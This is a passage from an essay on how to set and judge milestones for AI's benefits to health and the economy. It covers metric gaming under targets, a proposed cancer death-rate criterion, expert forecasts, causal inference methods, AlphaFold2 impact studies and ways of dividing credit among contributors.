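| An AI-designed vaccine stops an epidemic under an emergency authorisation | No | No |

The third and fifth rows are the most awkward, since most people would call both a triumph for AI. Both rules are reasonable for their own questions, but neither could show whether AI has made people healthier.

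### When the measure becomes the target

Even a well-written criterion can become unreliable once people have a reason to meet it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure used as a target tends to stop measuring well. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's original wording, which says that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it".

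In 2009 New Zealand's government told hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) examined records from four hospitals for 2007 to 2012, along with 68 interviews. About 10% of stays recorded as 360 to 369 minutes should end in each digit, but at one hospital the share recorded as exactly 360 minutes, just inside the limit, reached 24%. Staff at all four hospitals described "clock-stopping", which meant marking patients as gone while they were still in the department.

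One hospital improved its official score from 55.5% to 97.8%. By 2012, 24% of its recorded emergency patients had stayed less than 15 minutes, largely because it counted people whom family doctors had referred and who went straight to a short-stay unit. These patients were certain to meet the target, so counting them raised the score. The hospital that missed the target had the lowest published score, 84.8%, but some of its clinicians had resisted fudging the figures.

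Tenbensel and colleagues report that the target still benefited patients during the first 18 months, before the gaming intensified. This fits the theory fairly well. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the damage from pushing a measure depends on how often the gap between the measure and the true goal takes extreme values. When extreme gaps are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from the gap, and pushing the measure further is useless (the weak form of the law) or harmful (the strong form). If the target for AI were the number of approved drugs, for instance, companies could meet it with dozens of near-copies of existing medicines. These would be useless to patients, and harmful if they took trial places from better drugs.

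One defence against gaming is to use several measures, because a trick that improves one will often leave another unchanged or make it worse. *When Metrics Replace Values* (Chhabra, 2026) describes American emergency departments that had to reduce the share of patients who left without being seen. Some put a clinician in the waiting room so that patients technically counted as seen. Chhabra recommends measuring several patient outcomes together, and wants each measure reviewed or retired after a fixed period.

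Choosing outcomes that are hard to fake also helps, and death is harder to fake than a waiting time. Independent data matter just as much. In New Zealand, hospital staff recorded when patients arrived and left, and nobody outside the hospitals checked. Tenbensel and colleagues think gaming was inevitable under those conditions.

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) also suggests secrecy, random selection and choosing the measure afterwards. These suit AI milestones less well, because both sides are meant to accept a milestone in advance, and the loser would suspect any measure that appeared later. A compromise would be to publish twenty outcomes now and pick five at random at the deadline.

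### Turning "AI will cure cancer" into a criterion

The government's definition of the cancer death rate is a good place to start. Healthy People 2030, the federal programme of health targets, specifies the death records, the population estimates and the codes for the causes of death that count. A complete criterion could then look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome variable | Deaths from cancer (codes C00–C97 in the international classification) per 100,000 people, age-adjusted to the 2000 US standard population |
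| Population | All residents of the United States, with separate figures by sex, race, income and region |
| Baseline | The rate for 2026, and a trend fixed now at a fall of 1.3% a year |
| Threshold | A rate at least 50% below that of 2026 |
| Deadline | Deaths during 2036, judged on final figures by the end of 2039 |
| Role of AI | At least half of the fall beyond the trend would not have happened by 2036 without AI |
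| Data source | The National Vital Statistics System; if it closes or changes its method, state death records recalculated by the old method |
| Who decides | The published rate settles the first test. For AI's role, three epidemiologists with no stake in AI or drug companies, whom promoters and sceptics choose jointly before 2028, decide by majority |
| Partial success | A fall of 25% to 50% that passes the test of AI's role |
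| Failure | Anything else, including a 50% fall for which the panel cannot show AI's role |

The long deadline allows for the delay in publishing statistics. The American Cancer Society's January 2026 report, for example, included deaths only up to 2023. The 50% figure is an illustration, and a better one would draw on forecasts, but it is already demanding. The National Cancer Institute calculated that halving the cancer death rate in 25 years, the goal of President Biden's "Moonshot" programme, would take a fall of 2.7% a year. Halving it in ten years would take a fall of 6.7% a year, about five times the average annual fall since 1991.

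Suppose the rate falls by 1.3% a year from its 2022 level of 142.3 deaths per 100,000. It would be about 135 in 2026, and the threshold for 2036 would be about 68. The trend alone would bring the rate down to 118 by 2036. If the rate just reached the threshold, AI would have to account for about 25 of the further drop of 50 deaths per 100,000.

Estimating those 25 is the criterion's weakest part. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) credits the decline since 1991 largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, all of which will continue to some extent without AI. Lung cancer accounted for 37% of the reductions among men between 1990 and 2006, according to Jemal and colleagues, and most of that came from people quitting smoking. A fixed trend partly allows for such causes. But if a new weight-loss drug or a tobacco ban speeds up the decline, the panel will have to separate its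 effect from AI's, and honest experts may disagree.

The criterion doesn't test specifically for cures, either. Prevention and screening lower the death rate, and so do drugs that let people live with cancer until they die of something else. This is arguably an advantage, since patients care more about staying alive than about whether they count as cured, but it also means that someone who promised cures could meet the criterion without delivering one.

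A total for all cancers can also obscure a cure for one of them. In 1990 all cancers together killed 279.8 of every 100,000 American men, and Hodgkin lymphoma killed 0.9. Eliminating Hodgkin lymphoma would have lowered the total by 0.3%, too little for anyone to notice. Separate milestones for individual cancers would solve this, but they would also give promoters more chances to find a success. Promoters should therefore publish the full list in advance and report every result.

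The milestone could be wrongly judged as missed because of timing. Many of the people who die of cancer in 2036 will have fallen ill years earlier, so even a very effective drug approved in 2035 would barely change the 2036 death rate. Survival among patients with advanced cancer would respond sooner, so the panel should publish it as a proxy alongside the death rate, but not use it to decide whether the milestone was met.

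Death certificates can record the wrong cause of death, because doctors have to choose one underlying cause. Jemal and colleagues mention that a rise in American prostate cancer deaths in the late 1980s was probably an error of this kind. Publishing the death rate from all causes would help catch such errors. If doctors started to attribute cancer deaths to heart failure, the cancer death rate would fall but the total would not. The total would also show whether cancer deaths had fallen only because an epidemic had killed frail patients first.

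Finally, the criterion covers one rich country. *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* estimates that about 66% of cancer deaths in 2023 occurred outside high-income countries. Many countries lack up-to-date records, so a global version would rely partly on statistical models, and revising those models could determine whether the milestone was met. A few poorer countries with good death registration could have their own milestones, which would at least show whether the treatments had reached those countries.

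## Where should the bar be set, and can forecasts help to set it?

Halving the American cancer death rate in ten years would be hard because the rate has been falling only about a fifth as fast as that would require. Any threshold needs to be compared in this way with existing trends or forecasts. For example, experts expect tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria together to kill about a third fewer people in 2050 than in 2023 even if AI progress is slow, so a fall of that size would give an AI company little reason to claim a triumph. IHME's *GBD 2021 Forecasting* (2024), from the institute that leads the main global study of disease, also forecasts that ill health and early death from infectious diseases, malnutrition and complications of birth will decline between 2022 and 2050.

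Conditional forecasts can turn such expectations into a threshold. Forecasters estimate the same outcome twice, once assuming that AI progresses slowly and once assuming that it progresses rapidly. The estimate under slow progress is the baseline, and the estimate under rapid progress suggests how much it is reasonable to ask of AI. If the two are nearly the same, the outcome is a poor test, because forecasters expect AI progress to make little difference to it.

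### What the expert panel expects

The largest set of such forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since June 2025. The panel began with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. The institute also asks the same questions of about 60 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public.

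In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), panellists answer most numerical questions with a median, which is the number they think the true figure is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and a range around it. They also explain their reasoning in writing. The "median expert" is the one whose median is in the middle when the experts' medians are put in order.

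The paper also defines scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, but human-run laboratories still produce almost all scientific breakthroughs. In the rapid one, AI can surpass the best human minds and compress years of research into months or days. All three scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on Wave 10 of a survey, which asked experts about AI's possible benefits between 16 June and 7 July 2026. About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. In the same forecasts, life expectancy in the United States, now 79, rises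 to 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress.

These forecasts are large by ordinary standards but modest compared with Amodei's hope of a 150-year lifespan. That hope would be far too high a bar for the technology, since AI could add ten years to American lives and still be judged a failure.

The median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and gives only a one-in-ten chance of the 10% growth that Nadella asks for. Emerging and developing economies, which grew by 4.4% in 2025, would grow by close to 6%, roughly as fast as in the 2000s.

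The panel also forecast how much money American chatbot users would want, on average, to give up AI for a month. The median expert's answer was about $450 for 2026 and $1,500 for 2030 if progress is rapid. Some panellists pointed out that a minority of heavy users dominates this average, so it could rise steeply even if most users valued AI about the same as before.

Forecasters expect life satisfaction to change little by 2040, however fast AI advances. The world average was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6. Panellists noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID pandemic had shifted the average much. A flat score in 2040 would therefore be weak evidence that AI had failed to improve health or income, although someone who thinks happiness is the goal of progress could still count it against AI.

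Rapid progress also carries risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, in the previous survey, the panel expected rapid progress to make an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity about five times as likely.

### A dated criterion for three diseases

A good bar is one that the world will probably clear if AI progress is rapid and probably miss if it is slow. The median forecast for rapid progress is 500,000 deaths, so a forecaster who gives that figure expects the world to miss a bar set there half the time even if progress is rapid. With a bar of 1.65 million, the world would succeed about half the time even if progress were slow. Without the full range of forecasts, the midpoint between these two figures is a reasonable choice. It is about 1.1 million deaths, or 57% fewer than in 2023.

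Since 2050 is a long way off, the criterion also needs checkpoints. The panel's figures are for 2050 only, so the figures for earlier years are interpolations. In the slow case, deaths fall by 1.5% a year. In the rapid case, deaths follow the same path until 2030 and then fall by 7.2% a year, the rate needed to reach 500,000 by 2050.

| Year | Deaths, slow AI progress | Deaths, rapid AI progress | Pass mark: fall since 2023 |
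|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 2.1 million | 1.5 million | 28% |
| 2040 | 1.9 million | 1.1 million | 40% |
| 2045 | 1.8 million | 0.7 million | 50% |
| 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million | 57% |

Only the 2050 result would decide the matter. A miss in 2035 would be a warning, and anyone still promising success would have to explain how the world would catch up. A check at the end of 2030 should also establish whether AI progress has been rapid. If it has not, the pass marks no longer apply, because they assume rapid progress.

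The pass marks are percentages because the death counts are estimates. Rethink Priorities' *Better data for better disease burden estimates* examined the underlying data for ten conditions, including malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS, to find where the evidence was weakest. If statisticians revise their model in 2040, they may also change the figure for 2023. The judges should therefore take both years' figures from the same edition of the estimates.

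### Does AI account for the gap?

The two forecasts for 2050 differ by more than a million deaths, but that difference is not an estimate of how many lives AI would save. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) uses an election to explain why. Suppose forecasters in 2025 say the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. They may think only that a bad economy would help the Democrats win and would then continue into 2027.

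The same thing could happen with AI. Rapid progress takes enormous investment and a steady supply of chips, so it is more likely in a rich and peaceful world. Such a world would probably also spend more on mosquito nets and HIV drugs. This may explain part of the gap, but we can't tell how much from the forecasts alone.

The gap could also understate AI's contribution, because a full estimate would need a forecast of a world without AI. The slow scenario still includes AI that reviews scientific literature as well as a capable doctoral student. It also describes only the years to 2030, so AI could still advance quickly in 2031 and save many lives by 2050.

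In their written reasons, many panellists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much to reduce these deaths in the near term, because they blamed the high toll on poverty and inadequate health systems. Doctors can already cure most tuberculosis and keep people with HIV alive, but even a better drug will not help patients who never reach a clinic.

Several panellists answered that AI might reduce poverty. But others thought it would harm poor countries' economies by cutting off workers' usual route into more productive jobs or drawing factories back to rich countries. This is the weakest point of the disease forecast, because if poverty is the main obstacle, the fall to 500,000 depends on AI reducing poverty, which the panel's own growth forecasts do not show very clearly.

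A vaccine could avoid part of the problem, since a few injections are easier for a health system to deliver than months of pills. The only approved tuberculosis vaccine is more than a century old and gives limited protection to adolescents and adults, who spread most of the disease, according to Metaculus' *Frontiers Disease Prevention Report 2026* (2026). Two newer vaccines, M72/AS01E and MTBVAC, are in development. But because both already exist, the success of either would lower deaths in the slow scenario too.

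More aid could also bring deaths below the pass mark without any help from AI. Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Declines in Malaria, HIV and TB Deaths Threatened* reports that the combined death rate from the three diseases has fallen by 63% since 2002, or a little over 4% a year. If the rate kept falling at that pace while the population grew by 1% a year, the diseases would kill about 1 million people in 2050, slightly fewer than the pass mark allows. The panel's slow forecast therefore assumes a much slower decline. That may be right, since aid cuts, conflict and climate change all threaten progress, but a few governments could then make AI look successful by restoring their aid budgets.

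*The case for optimal investment in combating HIV, tuberculosis, and malaria*, a modelling study, estimates that the best use of available resources could save 23 million lives between 2027 and 2029, which gives an idea of how much depends on funding. The yearly figure is about three times the number of people these diseases now kill, presumably because the study assumes that existing programmes would otherwise lapse.

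One remedy is to add the confounding factor to the question. Forecasters could estimate deaths under slow and rapid AI progress, both with aid cut and with aid restored. Comparing slow with rapid progress while aid stays the same comes closer to AI's own effect. Alexander describes this approach and notes that ten such factors, each with two options, would create 1,024 combinations. He says it would be absurd to ask people for that many forecasts, but AI forecasters could produce them with little effort. However, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

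Such forecasts are also hard to check, because only one of the scenarios will happen. The institute is experimenting with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. They can't rerun the real 2030 this way, so the gap of more than a million deaths will always be partly a matter of judgement.

### AI's share of drug sales

An earlier LEAP question was closer to what AI companies do. It was about the percentage of sales of recently approved American drugs that would come from AI-discovered drugs and products derived from them. A drug is "recently approved" if the FDA approved it that year or the year before. It is "AI-discovered" if its developers made significant use of AI in a process that would probably not have happened without post-2022 AI capabilities.

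To settle the question, the institute's staff will go through the FDA's list of new drugs and check whether each company's account of the discovery describes a significant use of AI. If they aren't confident of the answer, at least five outside experts will decide by majority vote, also relying mostly on evidence from the companies.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts from 277 experts, collected in August and September 2025. The median was 1.6% for 2027, 5% for 2030 and 25% for 2040. For 2040, the most optimistic quarter of experts said 50% or more and the most pessimistic quarter 10% or less. The public's median was 15%. Superforecasters, who rarely expect more from AI than experts do, said 45%.

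Optimists pointed to early trials, in which 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase I, well above the usual rate. Pessimists replied that the advantage disappeared in Phase II, where about 40% succeeded, much as other drugs do. They also stressed that drugs have taken 10.5 years on average to get from the start of Phase I to approval. At that pace, a drug approved in 2040 would enter trials around 2029. The pessimists' argument is stronger for 2030, but by 2040 there is time for much better candidates to be approved.

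Some of the disagreement was over what "AI-discovered" means. Optimists tended to read it broadly, while pessimists wondered whether older statistical methods would count. Several optimists expected AI to become a standard tool of drug discovery by 2040. If that happens, the share could approach 100% even if no additional good drugs reached patients. The question measures how widely the industry uses AI and weights the answer by price, so one expensive blockbuster could count for more than several cheap cures for rare diseases.

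### How one question went wrong

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal describes an error in LEAP's first report that anyone writing a milestone could make. The report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked a different question: what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description at the end of 2030.

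Adapting titotal's example slightly, suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks 90% of panellists will choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% will choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

The institute planned to score single-number forecasts by squared error, which makes this average her best answer. If it scored them by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. So the same belief could lead her to answer 20%, 23% or 36%, depending on the question and the scoring.

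At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, since the scenario descriptions ran to several pages. The institute corrected its report to refer to 23% of panellists. It defended asking about the panel's verdict because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, whereas the panel's votes can be counted. That is a good reason to include such a question, but the direct question should be kept too, and titotal recommends asking both.

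Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also criticised the choice of scenarios. Panellists had to pick the best match among three, and even the slow one included robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, so anyone who expected less than that had no option that matched their view. Forecasts about milestones should ask about the outcome and the judges' verdict separately, and should allow for a result that fits none of the descriptions.

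### When expectations move

Another LEAP question shows how expectations of AI changed within a year. It uses the writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century") and agriculture at level 9 ("technology of the millennium"). Level 10 is for events like the rise of humans.

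In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panellists estimated AI's level in 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. In the second survey, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 in 2040 and a 35% chance of being higher.

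The scale is no use as a success criterion. Murphy and colleagues say the question will never be settled because it is inherently subjective, and two people could agree on every fact about AI in 2040 and still put it on different levels. The scale is useful for tracking expectations, which changed fairly little, with 74% of participants staying within one level of their first answer.

Expectations of AI's abilities have mostly been too low. In the summer of 2025, the median LEAP expert saw a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. As late as the summer of 2026, Alexander writes, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year, and AI then did so. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that over 18 months,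 superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic.

This record suggests that rapid progress is more likely than the panel thought. It is much weaker evidence of how many people will die of malaria if progress is rapid, because that also depends on clinics, incomes and aid. Forecasters could underestimate AI progress and still be too optimistic about health systems.

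Forecasts will keep changing, so a milestone should state the date of the forecast it is based on, and nobody should move the bar afterwards. If forecasters in 2030 expect only 300,000 deaths in 2050, that would be a good basis for a new milestone, but the 57% mark should stay where it is. Otherwise, promoters could lower it after bad news and critics could raise it after good news.

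## How much of an outcome can be credited to AI?

Suppose tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria kill 57% fewer people in 2050 than in 2023. That would meet the pass mark, but someone would still have to work out how much of the fall AI caused.

AI's effect on an outcome is the outcome with AI minus the counterfactual. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines an effect in this way for a single unit *u*, which could be a patient, a laboratory or a country:

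effect = *Y*(*u*, *t*) − *Y*(*u*, *c*)

*Y* is the outcome, *t* is the treatment (here AI) and *c* is the alternative (no AI). Nobody can observe *Y* under both *t* and *c* for the same unit, because a patient who takes a drug this year cannot also go through this year without it. Holland calls this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". For AI as a whole, the unit is the world, which has AI, so the outcome without AI is always the missing one. This makes it hard to credit AI with preventing a pandemic or avoiding emissions.

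Holland also stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative. "Without AI" could mean a world that never had machine learning, a world where progress stopped in 2022, or a world that lacks only Anthropic's models. If Anthropic's model found a drug that another company's model would have found a month later, Anthropic deserves credit for speeding up the discovery by a month, while AI as a whole might deserve credit for speeding it up by ten years. Anyone who claims credit for AI should therefore say which world they are comparing ours with.

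The simplest estimate compares the outcome before and after AI was used. This works if the outcome would otherwise have stayed the same, as a dark room presumably would if nobody touched the light switch. But cancer death rates were already falling before anyone used AI to design drugs, so the comparison doesn't work for them. Researchers therefore look for other people, places or things that can show what would have happened without AI.

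### What the main methods can recover

In a randomised trial, participants are assigned to treatment or control at random. If the groups are large enough, they should be alike on average in every other way, so the control group's results show roughly what would have happened to the treated group without the treatment. For this comparison to hold, participants must accept their assignment and stay until the end, and treating one group must not affect the other.

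A randomised trial estimates the average effect of a particular tool on the kind of people who took part. This suits AI tools in clinics, where researchers can assign some patients or doctors to use the tool. But researchers can't compare a world that has AI with one that doesn't, and a trial in twenty hospitals can't measure how much AI contributed to a drug it helped chemists find ten years earlier.

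Researchers can use difference-in-differences when people chose whether to adopt a tool. They measure how much the adopters changed and subtract how much everyone else changed. The assumption, known as parallel trends, is that both groups would have changed equally without the tool.

Researchers can estimate an AI tool's effect by assuming that laboratories with and without it would otherwise have increased their output equally, either by the same number of papers or by the same percentage. Suppose laboratories that adopt the tool go from 10 papers a year to 15, while the others go from 20 to 24. If both groups would have added four papers, the adopters would have reached 14 without the tool, so its effect is one paper a year. If both would have grown by 20%, the adopters would have reached 12, so the effect is three papers a year. Researchers can check which pattern held before the tool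 arrived, but they can't prove that it would have continued.

Synthetic controls are used to estimate the effect of an event on a single large unit, such as a country. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, explains the method using the reunification of Germany in 1990. To estimate its effect on West German incomes, he and two colleagues built a "synthetic" West Germany that was 42% Austria, 22% the United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% the Netherlands. They chose these weights so that the mixture resembled the real West Germany before 1990. Their estimate of the effect is the gap between real and synthetic incomes after that.

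The method needs comparison countries that the event did not affect, even indirectly. If reunification drew investment away from Austria, for example, the synthetic West Germany would be too poor and the estimated loss too small. The mixture must also closely match the real country before the event. If people acted in anticipation of the event, researchers must move the starting date back. The effect also has to be large compared with the outcome's usual ups and downs. If one country put AI into all its hospitals while similar countries waited, researchers could probably detect a 20% fall in deaths from sepsis, but not a 1% fall.

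An advantage of synthetic controls for judging milestones is that researchers can publish the weights before anyone knows the result. Neither promoters nor sceptics could then switch to a comparison that better suits their case.

### What AlphaFold2 did for research

AlphaFold2 is a good test case because its success surprised biologists and its predictions suddenly became freely available in July 2021. In *AI in Science* (2025), Ampudia Vicente and Richardson evaluated its effects using about 5 million publications, patents, protein structures and clinical articles. They did the work for the Innovation Growth Lab, a research organisation, with support from Google DeepMind, which made AlphaFold2. The Innovation Growth Lab says it kept control of the methods and conclusions.

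Ampudia Vicente and Richardson treated a citation of AlphaFold2 as a sign that someone had built on it. They compared papers, researchers and laboratories that cited it with a baseline of ordinary structural biology (the study of proteins' shapes). For researchers and laboratories, they matched the two groups on location, field and publication record, then used difference-in-differences.

They also compared AlphaFold2's users with people who built on three other kinds of leading work: other AI methods, ways of predicting protein structure without AI, and other advances in structural biology. These comparisons matter because people who quickly adopt any new method may be unusually able or well funded. If AlphaFold2's users had beaten the baseline but done no better than other early adopters, it would be hard to give AlphaFold2 itself much of the credit.

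Compared with the baseline, they found:

| Outcome | Papers | Researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental protein structures submitted | – | 45–49% more | 27% more |
| Publications | – | 2.5% more | 5.1% more |
| Citations received | 29% more | 8% more | 10% more |
| Disease-related research | No clear difference | 9.3% more likely | 5.0% more likely |
| Citations in clinical articles | About twice as likely | No clear difference | No clear difference |
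| Citations in patents | 37% more | 23% more | 34% more |

AlphaFold2's users stood out most from other early adopters in the number and novelty of the protein structures they submitted. Their gains in publications and, for the most part, in patent citations were similar to those of the other groups.

The study's largest figure, about 681,000 publications that cite AlphaFold2 directly or through a chain of other papers, is also its least informative. The same method links 585,000 publications to the leading work on protein prediction that did not use AI, so the fast growth of citation chains accounts for much of the total.

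Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they cannot claim to have isolated a causal link. Even after matching, the laboratories that used AlphaFold2 had more protein structures and patents on average than the others. A single citation of AlphaFold2 is also enough for the method to count a researcher as a user from then on.

All these outcomes are far removed from patients' health, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson did not measure whether patients lived longer. They report that 267 clinical articles cited papers that built directly on AlphaFold2, and that 5,758 cited papers further down the citation chain. "Clinical" here includes observational studies as well as trials, and some of the citations may be only background.

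DeepMind gives a more flattering account in *AlphaFold*, a post for the system's fifth anniversary. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) report there that research linked to AlphaFold2 is twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, but they leave out the finding that researchers and laboratories showed no clear increase. They also say that over 30% of AlphaFold-related research focuses on disease. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found disease-related terms in 9.4% of the papers that cited AlphaFold2 directly and 14.8% of those further along the citation chain. The two may define disease research differently, but the post doesn't give a definition.

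Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold2 by comparing two groups of proteins instead of comparing eager adopters with everyone else. Scientists had already worked out the structures of about 8% of the proteins in a large curated database, so AlphaFold2's predictions added little for those. For the rest, the predictions were mostly new information.

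The solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers about them on average, so Hill and Stein assumed that research on both groups would otherwise have grown by the same percentage. They found that basic research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to the solved ones, and by 2024 the relative increase was 35–40%. Because these increases are relative, the total amount of research would not have changed if every additional paper on an unsolved protein came from someone who would otherwise have studied a solved one.

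Hill and Stein also found that scientists were determining protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before AlphaFold2. This could still be consistent with the 45–49% increase among AlphaFold2's users. Those users may have been about to submit more structures anyway, or other researchers may have submitted fewer. In either case, adding up the users' gains would overstate the field's overall gain.

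### Credit for bringing a treatment forward

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who argues that people should measure the good they do against "what would have happened anyway". For a discovery, this often means giving credit for how much sooner it was made.

Suppose AI helps researchers find a treatment that averts 100,000 deaths a year, and patients start to receive it in 2034. Without AI, chemists would have found it by ordinary methods and patients would have received it in 2036. AI's credit is

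2 years × 100,000 deaths a year = 200,000 deaths.

The company behind the AI could truthfully say that the treatment prevents 2 million deaths in its first 20 years, but the later discovery would have prevented 1.8 million of them by the same date. From 2036, patients would have had the treatment with or without AI, so AI gets no credit for the lives the treatment saves after that.

The answer is the same if doctors adopt the treatment gradually, as long as they would otherwise have adopted it at the same pace starting two years later. But in that case the full 200,000 appears only after adoption has levelled off, so a count made in 2036 would be too low.

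The two-year figure is the hardest part to estimate. If the chemists had an even chance of needing two more years or ten, the average delay would be six years, and AI's expected credit would be 600,000 deaths prevented. If nobody would ever have found the treatment without AI, the credit would grow by 100,000 for every year that doctors used it. Rival projects are probably the best evidence of how long the delay would have been. If two other companies were already testing drugs against the same protein without AI, a claim that AI saved ten years would be hard to believe.

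### Credit when AI is not enough

Almost every treatment needs more than AI. Suppose a benefit of 100 units requires both an AI system that designs a drug and a network of hospitals that tests it. If either were missing, the benefit would be zero, so each has a counterfactual credit of 100. Both credits are correct, but they add up to 200, twice the actual benefit.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the total instead. It credits each contributor with the average amount they add across all the orders in which the contributors could have joined. Whichever of the AI system and the network joins first adds nothing, and the other then adds 100, so each gets (0 + 100) ÷ 2 = 50. EA Forum's *Shapley values* notes that these credits always add up to the total and that contributors who add the same amount get the same credit.

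Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, uses an example with two donors to show how counterfactual credit can mislead people who are trying to maximise it. The donors can work together to produce a benefit of 15, and each gets counterfactual credit for all 15. Or they can fund separate projects that produce 10 each, for a total of 20. Each donor gets more counterfactual credit by working together, but the separate projects do more good. A donor maximising their Shapley value would choose the separate projects, where it is 10 rather than 7.5.

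Counterfactual credit is the right measure for deciding whether to fund, delay or ban AI while everything else stays in place. If the hospitals will be there anyway, giving up the AI system loses the whole 100. The Shapley value is better for sharing a prize or listing what AI, hospitals and regulators each contributed, because counterfactual credits cannot simply be added up.

The earlier criterion for cancer deaths uses counterfactual credit, because it measures how much of the fall would not have happened without AI. If AI passed that test, a screening programme that the new treatments depended on might pass it too.

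Both rules give odd results in some cases:

| What the benefit of 100 requires | Counterfactual credit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system and a trial network | 100 each | 50 each |
| An AI system, a trial network and a regulator | 100 each | 33 each |
| Either of two companies' AI models | 0 each | 50 each |

In the second row, AI's Shapley value falls only because someone added the regulator to the list of contributors. A promoter of AI will want a short list and a sceptic will want a long one, so they should agree on the list before they calculate anything. In the third row, removing one company's model changes nothing because the other company's model would have produced the same outcome. Neither company gets any counterfactual credit, although AI as a whole deserves all 100.

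### When hardly anyone works without AI

Estimating what would have happened without AI gets harder as AI spreads, because fewer people are left who don't use it. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran into this problem with software developers. In early 2025 it asked experienced programmers to work on their own projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

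METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then, more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made the problem worse.

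Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first experiment and 4% less for new recruits, but given the margins of error, the true effect could have been zero in both groups. METR thinks the real speedup is probably larger, since the missing developers and tasks are likely to be those that AI helps most. Randomisation still worked for the tasks that developers submitted, but those tasks no longer represented their work. Something similar could happen in medicine if hospitals that rely on AI refuse to join trials in which some patients go without it.

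Spillovers are harder to deal with than refusals. Hassabis and colleagues report that over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries have used AlphaFold's database, so hardly any countries remain from which to build a synthetic comparison without it. Biologists who have never used the database still read papers by people who have. A study will understate AI's effect if the comparison group benefits from AI in this way, and overstate it if the group loses staff or funding to AI projects.

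Researchers can still compare using more AI with using less, or this year's model with last year's. These comparisons help people decide whether to buy the new model, but they don't easily add up to the effect of AI as a whole, because the value of each model depends on what people have already built around earlier ones.

Governments could preserve some of the evidence by acting early. If they introduced a medical AI tool region by region, in random order, the last regions would serve as a comparison group for a year or two. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay for its own studies, as well as giving developers set tasks, which they cannot withhold. It has also considered assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, but expects this would discourage even more people from taking part.

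### Testing the story link by link

Evaluators can use contribution analysis when there is no good comparison group. They write down, step by step, how a tool is supposed to have led to an outcome. They then look for evidence that each step happened and for other explanations of it. If the evidence supports every step and counts against the other explanations, they conclude that the tool contributed to the outcome.

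Hill and Stein's results can be arranged as a contribution analysis, though they did not present their study as one. The hypothesis would be that AlphaFold2's predictions help biologists understand neglected proteins, which leads to new drugs and then to healthier patients.

| Link | Evidence | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists use the predictions | With the most common experimental method, over half of new structures without a close known relative came to use an AlphaFold model as a starting point | Yes |
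| They study neglected proteins more | Research on unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to solved ones | Probably |
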